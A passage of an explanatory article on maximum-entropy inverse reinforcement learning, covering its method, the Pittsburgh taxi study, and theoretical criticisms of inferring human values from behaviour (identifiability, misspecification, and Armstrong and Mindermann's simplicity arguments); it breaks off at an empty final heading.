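# Criticisms of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn human values

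## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gets a reward function from behaviour

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) is one method of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and researchers use it to represent what an agent wants. Brian Ziebart, Andrew Maas and colleagues, then at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) and tested it on the behaviour of taxi drivers. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to models of very large populations of interacting agents.

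The method matters to AI safety because some researchers have proposed IRL as a way to teach machines human values. Critics argue that it is unsafe to treat a reward inferred this way as what a person values. Ziebart and his co-authors had the narrower aim of predicting and imitating behaviour.

### From routes to rewards

A driver crossing a city is always in some state, which here means a road segment. At each intersection the driver has a few possible actions, such as turning left or going straight on, and each action leads to another state. A policy specifies which action the driver takes in every state, or how likely the driver is to take each one. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with a record of the driver's trips and tries to infer the reward function.

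Ziebart and colleagues first made the reward linear in features of the road. A feature is anything one can count along a path, such as miles of interstate or the number of hard left turns. Each feature has a weight, and a path's reward is found by multiplying each count by its weight and adding the results. If a mile of local road has weight -3 and a hard left turn has weight -1, a path with two miles of local road and one hard left turn has a reward of -7.

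The next step turns rewards into probabilities. Write $f_\zeta$ for the list of feature counts along a path $\zeta$, and $\theta$ for the list of weights. Then

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all the available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.72.

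Suppose a driver can take three routes to the airport, with total rewards of 0, -1 and -2. The exponentials of these rewards are 1, 0.368 and 0.135, which add up to $Z = 1.503$. Dividing each exponential by $Z$ gives a probability of about 66.5% that the driver takes the first route, 24.5% the second and 9.0% the third.

The fitting procedure looks for weights that make the model's average feature counts equal the averages in the recorded trips. It starts from a guess, computes the average feature counts those weights imply, and compares them with the drivers' own. It then raises the weight on interstate miles if the drivers covered more of them than the model predicts, and lowers the weight on left turns if they made fewer. Listing every path through a city would take far too long, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forwards from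 the start to get the expected number of visits to each road. When each action has only one possible outcome, the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck on an answer that is only locally best.

To see how the weight is fitted, suppose the only feature in the airport example is minutes of delay, the three routes have delays of 0, 1 and 2 minutes, and the weight is -1. The model's average delay is then about 0.42 minutes. If the recorded drivers' average delay is also 0.42 minutes, the fitted weight is -1. If their average delay is one minute, the fitted weight is 0, because picking among the three routes at random also gives an average delay of one minute.

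Many probability distributions over paths would match the drivers' feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose among them using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits the constraints, so that it favours no path more than the matching requires. The exponential formula is the result of applying this rule, not of a study of how drivers make mistakes. But anyone who reads the fitted weights as what the drivers want is using the formula as a human model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces the person's behaviour.

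### Three models that share an exponential

Two similar models also appear in the criticisms. Boltzmann rationality applies the exponential to single actions instead of whole paths. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022), the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected long-run reward from taking that action and then acting optimally, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours the best action.

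Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between MaxEnt IRL and Boltzmann rationality with three routes of equal reward from A to B. Two roads leave A. One goes all the way to B as route 3, and the other forks into routes 1 and 2. MaxEnt IRL gives each route a probability of one third. Boltzmann rationality splits the probability evenly at A, since both roads are equally good, and again at the fork, so route 3 gets 50% and the others get 25% each. Its percentages change on the trip back from B to A, though the roads are the same. In larger networks, this effect can make the highest-reward policy less probable than a worse one.

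The third model, maximum causal entropy, deals with chance. The 2008 paper handled uncertain outcomes with an approximation that works only if randomness has little effect on behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows how this approximation can fail. In its example, an agent can take a slow, certain path to a goal with a reward of 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands in a state with a reward of -100. The 2008 formula treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, with a small fixed penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. If the agent discounts delayed rewards heavily enough, the formula predicts that it will take the shortcut, even though the shortcut's expected reward is much lower.

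Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by letting each action depend only on what the agent knows at the time. The agent in their model maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in its own actions. Its choices follow from a pair of equations:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\text{soft}}(s')\right], \qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$$

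Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$. At the fork, having two equally good routes makes $V^{\text{soft}}$ higher by log 2 than having only one. The road to the fork is therefore twice as likely to be chosen as route 3, and each of the three routes again has probability one third. When each action has only one possible outcome, maximum causal entropy and the 2008 model give the same probabilities.

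Critics often conflate the three. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends Boltzmann rationality partly by citing Ziebart's maximum-entropy papers, then lists its limitations. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) presents a Boltzmann model over whole trajectories as the solution to the maximum-entropy problem, and *LESS is More* (2020) likewise uses the name "Boltzmann" for choices among whole trajectories. This is understandable, because the formulas are the same for a single choice among whole trajectories. But they differ once one decision follows another, so a theorem about action-by-action Boltzmann rationality does not automatically hold for MaxEnt IRL.

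### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their map of the roads around Pittsburgh had over 300,000 segments. They described each path by 22 counts, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They dropped about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted the weights on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. For each test trip, the model predicted the route from its start and destination.

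The predicted routes matched 78.79% of the distance the drivers covered, against 72.38% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. MaxEnt IRL matched at least 90% of the route on 52.98% of trips, against 43.12% for the fastest-route model. The team later added traffic conditions and time of day, and *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* reports that the share of distance matched rose to 82.6%.

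These are good results for prediction, but it's less clear how much the path formula contributed. The Boltzmann model, fitted to the same features, matched 77.30% of the distance, so most of the gain over the fastest route seems to come from learning weights for road features at all. The test compared predicted routes with the routes drivers took. Nobody asked the drivers what they cared about, so we can't tell from the study whether the fitted weights reflect their values.

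### What the guarantee covers

The method has a guarantee, which Ziebart and colleagues took from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). If reward is linear in the features, a driver's average reward depends only on the driver's average feature counts. A learner with the same average counts as the demonstrator therefore earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are, even if the learner's estimate of them is badly wrong.

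The guarantee holds only if the features include everything the demonstrator cares about and the recorded averages are accurate, which takes enough data. Abbeel and Ng showed that when the reward is only approximately linear in the features, the loss from their own algorithm grows at most in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation. The guarantee also covers only average reward. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, including Ziebart, point out that people often settle for behaviour that is good enough, by standards that shift with skill, fatigue or the weather. An imitator that matches their average reward may still fall short of those standards on a particular occasion.

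Neither Abbeel and Ng (2004) nor Ziebart and colleagues (2008) claimed to recover the true weights. Abbeel and Ng wrote that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". Ziebart and colleagues called finding the exact weights "an ill-posed problem", because many sets of weights, including all zeros, make the observed trips optimal.

The guarantee covers a learner that copies the demonstrator's feature counts but does not, in general, cover a planner that maximises the fitted reward function. For example, a driver might prefer the harbour road (true reward 1) to the ring road (true reward 0), but misread a sign and end up on the ring road in seven trips out of ten. MaxEnt IRL then fits a reward about 0.85 higher for the ring road. A learner that follows the fitted probabilities takes the ring road 70% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.3,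 the same as the driver. A planner that maximises the fitted reward takes the ring road every time and gets a reward of 0.

For control problems with quadratic costs, however, Ziebart and colleagues showed in 2010 that the optimal controller for the fitted cost does at least as well as the demonstrator under the true cost. In their simulation, a controller trained on five clumsy attempts to hover a helicopter outperformed those attempts. But that result depends on the quadratic form, and assuming that human values have this form would be a large leap.

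### From imitation to values

The criticisms are mostly about a later use of IRL, which is to learn what a person prefers. Skalse and Abate point out that this use needs the reward itself to be right, whereas an engineer who wants a machine to imitate a task needs the reward only as a means, and it makes little difference whether it corresponds to anything in the demonstrator's head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of using IRL to learn preferences. Steinhardt and Evans, who credit the proposal chiefly to Russell and think it promising overall, note that artificial agents far more powerful than any human would eventually act on the values they had inferred.

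In *What is narrow value learning?*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning. Ambitious value learning tries to infer the values by which people judge situations to be good, well enough that a machine can apply them to new situations and do better than people would. Narrow value learning tries only to produce the behaviour people want within some domain, with no expectation that it will generalise to new circumstances. The domain can be as small as one person's taste in food or as broad as helping someone achieve their life goals. Shah doubts that ambitious value learning is feasible. He classes most work on IRL as narrow and notes that the early algorithms tried to match the features of a demonstration, not to exceed them.

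For a narrow use, such as a navigation app that recommends routes in Pittsburgh, the taxi weights only have to produce routes that drivers find sensible. A system that used the same weights to redesign the city's road network would rely on them in situations where no driver had made a choice. It would then matter a lot whether the drivers took the interstate because they liked it or because a dispatcher had told them to.

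## How much of the reward function behaviour can fix

Even if people chose exactly as maximum causal entropy describes, and a researcher could watch them indefinitely, the data would not single out one reward function. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability. The reward functions that remain have a lot in common, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless for some uses and dangerous for others.

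### What a correct model leaves open

Noise in people's choices helps identify their reward function. Someone who always takes the best action reveals only which action is best, which is why even all-zero weights could explain the taxi trips. When choices follow maximum causal entropy, their frequencies also reveal how much better one action is than another. If someone takes option X 73% of the time and option Y 27% of the time, the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so X is worth about 1 more than Y in the long run. A reward of zero everywhere would produce an even split, so it can't explain these choices.

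The percentages do not show when the reward arrives, though. Suppose X takes two steps, with a reward at each, and Y gives a reward of 0. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.90, X is worth 1 if it gives +1 now and nothing later, but also if it gives -179 now and +200 one step later, because -179 + 0.90 × 200 = 1. Both reward functions imply that the person takes X 73% of the time, so watching for longer will never distinguish them.

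These two reward functions differ by potential shaping, which adds and subtracts state-dependent amounts of reward so that the ranking of policies does not change. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Then change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

$$\text{new reward} = \text{old reward} + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example, the halfway state of option X has a potential of -200 and every other state has a potential of 0. This subtracts 180 from the reward for the first step and adds 200 to the reward for the second. Along any path, the changes cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which doesn't depend on what the person does next.

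Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out the size of this ambiguity in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They proved that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of long-run value for each state, exactly one reward function produces both the policy and those values. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state's value. On the Pittsburgh taxi map, over 300,000 numbers would be free if Ziebart and his co-authors had not tied the reward to 22 features.

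Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also let it depend on the action's outcome, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose a drawbridge on a road is up half the time. A reward of 0 when the bridge is down and -2 when it is up averages -1, as does a reward of -1 in both cases, so a driver with either reward function behaves the same. Behaviour reveals only the average, and it reveals nothing about the reward for outcomes that never happen.

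The remaining ambiguity in the reward function doesn't matter as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved in their earlier paper that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, shifts of reward between chance outcomes, and multiplication by a positive constant. If the causal-entropy model is correct, only the shaping and the shifts remain undetermined. A planner that maximises the fitted reward in that environment therefore does as well as one that maximises the true reward. This guarantee is stronger than the one for copying a demonstrator's feature counts, but it depends on an exact human model and unlimited data.

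The guarantee does not hold in a new environment. If the drawbridge operator starts leaving the bridge down nine times out of ten, one reward function for the road now averages -0.2 and the other still averages -1. A planner comparing the road with a detour worth -0.5 would take the bridge under the first and the detour under the second. Changing the discount factor also breaks the guarantee for potential shaping, because the added amounts no longer cancel. In the form Cao and colleagues use, where each action has a single average reward, changing where actions lead also prevents them from cancelling. Skalse and Abate conclude that the standard human models cannot guarantee that a learned reward transfers to new dynamics or a new discount factor, even with no error in the model. The guarantee survives only a change of starting point. Ambitious value learning needs rewards that transfer much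 more widely, since a system that redesigns a city's roads changes the dynamics.

### What a second environment adds

Data from more than one environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose someone else has the same reward function as the person choosing between X and Y, but a discount factor of 0.89, and takes X only 27% of the time. For them, X must be worth -1. Writing $r_1$ for X's immediate reward and $r_2$ for its later one, we now have two equations:

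$$r_1 + 0.90\,r_2 = 1, \qquad r_1 + 0.89\,r_2 = -1$$

The only solution is $r_1 = -179$ and $r_2 = 200$.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version. If two agents face sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors, their policies either determine a shared reward function up to a constant added everywhere or show that the agents don't share one. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the ambiguity remains if one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same new function. This would happen with two road maps that differ at a single junction, because any potential that is equal at the junction's old and new destinations has the same effect on both maps.

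Cao and colleagues point out that even when the theorem applies, the estimated reward can be very sensitive to noise. In the example, if the first person took X 75% of the time instead of 73%, the estimate of the later reward would rise from 200 to about 210, because the calculation divides by the difference between the discount factors, which is only 0.01. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.50, the same change would move the estimate by about 0.25. But researchers cannot set a person's discount factor, and two people who discount very differently may well want different things. Changing the dynamics is easier, since roads often close, but this works cleanly only if the reward for an action does not depend on where the action leads.

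Economists reached the same point earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on models of repeated choice. It restates the result for rewards that depend on state and action, where two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a potential. Economists resolve the ambiguity by assuming the reward of one action in every state. In a classic model of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost the modeller already knows.

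This produces a single answer, but the answer is right only if the declaration is. If a modeller declares that the second step of option X has a reward of 0, the method infers a reward of +1 for the first step. If the true rewards are -179 and +200, the model would predict that someone with a discount factor of 0.89 takes X 73% of the time, when they would really take it 27% of the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the economists' approach to other kinds of declaration, such as fixing the average reward in each state. Its theorems show that the choice of declaration makes no difference when comparing policies in the observed environment. It does affect predictions about new dynamics or discount factors, which a theory of someone's values would need to get right. A transport company knows what an engine costs, but it's hard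 to think of an action whose worth to a person we know in advance in every situation.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the human model is exactly right, which no model of people will ever be. Misspecification is the mismatch between the assumed human model and how people really act. We would hope that a small mismatch leads to a small error in the reward.

Skalse and Abate first applied a stricter test, under which a mismatch is harmless only if it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For the causal-entropy model, the only harmless mismatch is an error in the weight on randomness. This error is harmless because the policy depends only on the ratio of reward to weight. If the true weight is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learner infers every reward at half its true size, which doesn't change the ranking. Every other mismatch changes the ranking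 for at least some reward functions. Boltzmann rationality does equally badly on this test. It does better on a weaker test that requires only the best policies to stay the same, where it tolerates any person who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

An all-or-nothing test does not distinguish trivial errors from disastrous ones. Skalse and Abate made this point themselves, and guessed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they returned to the question using a measure of distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are roughly unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that their guess fails in the worst case.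 However small the error in the discount factor, in any environment where actions make a difference, some true reward functions lead to an inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one.

For example, suppose option X truly gives a reward of -179 now and +200 one step later, and option Y gives 0. X is worth +1 at a discount factor of 0.90 and -1 at 0.89. Suppose also that the person's discount factor is 0.89, so they mostly choose Y, but the learner assumes it is 0.90. The true reward function would then imply that the person mostly chooses X, so the learner rejects it and fits another, such as -1 for X now and nothing later. At the learner's discount factor, the fitted and true reward functions rank X and Y in opposite orders.

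Planning with the person's own discount factor may not solve the problem. The learner could equally have settled on +179 now and -200 later, which is also worth -1 at a discount factor of 0.90 and so fits the data just as well. At 0.89, the person's own discount factor, it is worth +1, so a planner would choose X even though the person prefers Y.

A wrong model of the dynamics can lead to similar errors. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person moves around a slippery grid, where trying to go right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Two different reward functions can both give an average reward of +1 for going right on this grid, even though without slipping one would reward going right and the other would reward going left. A learner that ignores the slipping would infer from the person's behaviour that they like going right, when their reward for a clean step to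 the right might be negative.

A tiny error in the observed policy can also reverse an inferred preference. If X is worth 0.01 more than Y, the person takes X 50.25% of the time, and if it is worth 0.01 less, 49.75%, so a miscount of half a percentage point is enough. This may not matter if the person is nearly indifferent, but people can also choose almost at random when they care about the options but don't understand them. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can consist mostly of large potentials that cancel, with a very small part that affects behaviour.

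The X-and-Y reversal needs rewards about 200 times larger than the difference between the options. If no reward could exceed 10 in size, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change X's value by at most 0.1 and could reverse only near-ties. The same error matters more over long delays. A reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 3.7 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 1.3 at 0.98, so giving up a reward of 2 now to get it is worthwhile only at 0.99.

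Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis, in which a model fails if there is a single bad pair of reward functions. They accept that restricting the allowed rewards may remove such pairs, provided that the true reward stays in the set. Their theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every reward function, but do not establish how large the error would be for the rewards people typically have.

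### A bound under extra conditions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions under which small mismatches do lead to small errors. They also found a bad worst case. For any recorded data set in a task with continuous actions, they could construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the data set. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, and it does look contrived.

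Their main result is more hopeful. The expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the model's action probabilities and the person's, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The bound requires that one reward function fit the data best, with no ties, and that both sets of action probabilities be "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters. Roughly, the second condition means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this second condition.

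The bound is consistent with the X-and-Y example because it is loose enough to allow almost any error in the reward. For an error in the discount factor, Hong and colleagues' formula limits the KL divergence to an amount that grows with the size of the largest reward. With rewards of up to 200 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is about 727, while the actual divergence at the choice between X and Y is about 0.46.

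The paper also reports experiments in small grid worlds, where the simulated person either underestimated the role of chance or was too short-sighted. Experiments in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, used simulated players and then recordings of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. In every case, a smaller mismatch went with a smaller reward error. I would not rely on this too heavily.

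Each task had a single unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. For the human data, the researchers improved the learner's model by mixing in a policy trained to copy those same people, which presupposes a model of how they behave, the hardest thing to obtain. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reported less encouraging results from other simulations, in which wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inferred reward far more than the irrationality itself did.

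Skalse and Abate object to the bound on three grounds. First, distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, since two reward functions can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, as with +0.01 and -0.01 above. Second, most real problems have many best-fitting reward functions rather than one. Third, Hong and colleagues do not establish whether log-concavity holds in typical cases.

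The objection about ties is strongest when rewards are unrestricted, and restricting them to a short list of features can often answer it. The log-concavity condition is harder to defend because it covers how the real person would act under reward functions they do not have, which nobody can observe. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could get "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

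### Why a good fit is weak evidence

If rewards are unrestricted, a wrong model of the human can still fit the data well, so a bad fit may not reveal the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that, for any policy that gives every action some probability, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability reproduces the policy perfectly under the MaxEnt model.

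For example, the reward function inferred for the driver who misread the sign for the harbour road fits the driver's trips perfectly but reverses the driver's preference. Testing it on new trips past the same sign would not reveal the problem, because the driver would go on misreading the sign.

Observing behaviour in a second environment can test the assumptions used to infer the reward. When each state has more than two actions, Cao and colleagues' equations generally outnumber the unknowns, so there may be no single reward function that fits both policies. In that case at least one assumption is wrong, but it could be the human model, the discount factors or the assumption that the reward stayed the same.

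A limited set of features also makes the model partly testable. In the earlier example, the three routes to the airport have delays of 0, 1 and 2 minutes. If drivers take them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, their average delay is 0.7 minutes. If delay is the only feature, the weight that matches this average predicts shares of about 49.5%, 31% and 19.5%. No other weight does much better, because the model's shares must rise or fall steadily with delay. Observing more trips would not close the gap between the predicted and actual shares. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when the features are distinct enough, the estimate converges to the best-fitting weights even if no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

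A modeller cannot tell from the misfit alone what caused it. The slowest route may pass a bakery that drivers like and that the list of features omits, or drivers may wrongly remember the middle route as the slowest. Adding a feature for the bakery will improve the fit in either case, and the fitted weight will then imply that drivers like the bakery, even if they only misremembered the routes.

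## Whether values can be separated from mistakes without assumptions

More evidence might settle whether the drivers like the bakery or misremember the routes. A researcher could ask them, or show them a map and see whether they change their route. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the extreme case, in which a researcher already knows everything a person would do in any situation.

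### A complete record of behaviour

In the post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano considers the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks this problem is "wide open", and very tough even if the person makes simple decisions in a toy world.

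Interviewing the person adds nothing, because the table already contains their answers to every question. For the driver who misreads the harbour road sign and ends up on the ring road, the table shows what they do when the sign is muddy, what they do when it is clean, and what they say when someone points out the error. These entries fit a driver who wants the harbour road, but they fit equally well a driver who likes the ring road when signs are muddy and the harbour road when they are clean. Most of us would choose the first reading because we have a view about what mistakes look like, which does not come from the table.

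A machine that only has to drive as well as the driver doesn't need to separate the driver's values from their mistakes. If it predicts the driver perfectly, it can copy them perfectly, but in Christiano's words this leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the driver, the machine needs a model of mistakes so that it knows which parts of their behaviour to discard. Researchers usually judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour, but two models that divide the same behaviour differently into wants and mistakes can predict it equally well.

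Christiano doubts that anyone could write down the right model of human error. Existing IRL methods treat errors either as noise in the data or, as in MaxEnt IRL, as random choices that favour better actions. But people are not rational agents with noise added. Christiano suspects that the most principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by a person's values.

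Christiano accepts that the problem is manageable in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, so his argument does not count against the Pittsburgh study. He thinks the same approach probably fails for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. He does not prove this, and he still regards inferring goals from behaviour as a promising line of research.

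### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned part of this argument into theorems. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy $\pi$:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

The planner here belongs to the person, not to a machine acting for them, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows the policy completely and wants to recover $p$ and $R$.

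Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. A driver who always takes the fastest route to the airport could therefore like delay, dislike it or care only about crossing bridges.

This ambiguity differs from the one Cao and colleagues studied, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites both results for the claim that demonstrations do not robustly identify rewards. Cao and colleagues took the human model as given, and observing the person in a second environment could then remove most of the ambiguity. A second environment may not help when the human model is left open, as it is in Armstrong and Mindermann's work, because any reward function can still be paired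 with a planner that produces the behaviour seen there.

They also consider a machine designed to limit the damage from not knowing the reward function. The machine's regret is the reward it loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. Using a result from Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupted reward signals, they show that for any policy the machine follows, under some reward function its regret is at least half the largest possible.

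Let $D$ be the gap between the best and worst policies under the reward function where that gap is largest. If the machine's policy falls $x$ short of the best, its regret is $x$. Reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies, so the machine's regret becomes $D - x$. The two regrets add up to $D$, so at least one of them is $D/2$ or more. For example, if three routes are worth 0, -1 and -2 to a driver who dislikes delay, the gap is 2. Always choosing the middle route then loses 1, and it also loses 1 if the driver enjoys delay and the signs are reversed.

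This is a worst-case bound and assigns no probabilities. Anyone with good reason to think that drivers dislike delay can do much better than half, but that reason has to come from something other than the policy.

### Whether simplicity can choose

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points, and they usually choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, would identify the right planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

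Their answer depends on three "degenerate" pairs, which reproduce a person's behaviour without telling us anything useful about it. For someone who always takes the ring road to work, the pairs amount to these descriptions:

- The person wants nothing. Every reward is 0, and the planner outputs the ring road regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. Taking the ring road has a reward of 1, anything else has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
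- The person hates everything they do. Taking the ring road has a reward of -1, anything else has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that all three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Suppose the shortest program for a fitting pair has 1,000,000 characters. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. If those lines take 200 characters, none of the three degenerate pairs needs more than 1,000,200.

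The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which those extra lines are short. Someone could rig a language so that the single character 0 stands for the true pair and every alternative takes a billion characters. No generally accepted definition of "reasonable" excludes such languages, but the extra lines perform basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list, which ordinary languages express briefly.

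Ruling out the degenerate pairs would still leave the problem of negation. For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define a negated planner $-p$ that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Negating the planner and the reward function together changes nothing about the behaviour:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Under the MaxEnt model, rewards of 0, -1 and -2 for the three routes to the airport give shares of about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the same shares if the planner favours low rewards, making each probability proportional to $e^{-\text{reward}}$, because the exponentials are the same. But a machine that maximised these negated rewards would send every driver down the route drivers take least often. The two descriptions of the drivers differ by a pair of minus signs, so their complexity is about equal.

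Armstrong and Mindermann prove all of this, given a reasonable language. They also conjecture that the pair we would recognise as a fair account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they only argue for this and do not prove it.

One of their reasons is that a fair account has to include how large each bias is, not just that it exists. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A fair account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. For example, some participants changed their minds when Slovic and Tversky argued with them about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risk. Finally, people have sought a simple theory of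 human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

### Kokotajlo's objection

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that these reasons show only that a fair account of a person is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the fair account might be the shortest way to generate it. If so, the program for a degenerate pair, which contains the whole policy, would contain the fair account plus a few extra lines. A search for the simplest pair would then find the fair account first.

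Kokotajlo added that the argument, if it worked, would prove too much, because the same reasoning would apply to physics. Physicists describe the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, but they could also write down a degenerate "law" that outputs the recorded history whatever the initial conditions. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens, and unlimited data would eventually let them do so. But the observer in the theorem can already predict the person perfectly and still has to separate wants from mistakes. He also argued that a fair account of those wants and mistakes contains more information than the policy, because it implies how far each action falls short of the best one in every situation. The degenerate pairs imply the same shortfall everywhere. Kokotajlo replied that this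 argument assumes its conclusion, since there might be a short way to compute the shortfalls from the policy. Armstrong agreed that there might be, but took the failure to find one so far as evidence that none exists.

Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture remains unproved, and he is right that "almost as simple" does not mean "equally simple". If each extra bit of program length halves a pair's probability, a pair 10 bits shorter than its negation is 1,024 times as likely. But the theorem only limits the difference in length. It doesn't establish which pair is shorter, so simplicity could just as well favour the negated one.

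The objection is also of little use to anyone building a system, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody could run the search. Kokotajlo does not believe the fair account is the simplest one. He expects the best theory of a human brain to have many components, with room for philosophical argument about which a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

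Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even when a program is penalized for its running time, the account on which the person wants nothing stays close to the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Shah thinks the proof suggests, but doesn't establish, that the ordinary machine-learning techniques for favouring simple models would fail too.

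### What MaxEnt IRL assumes

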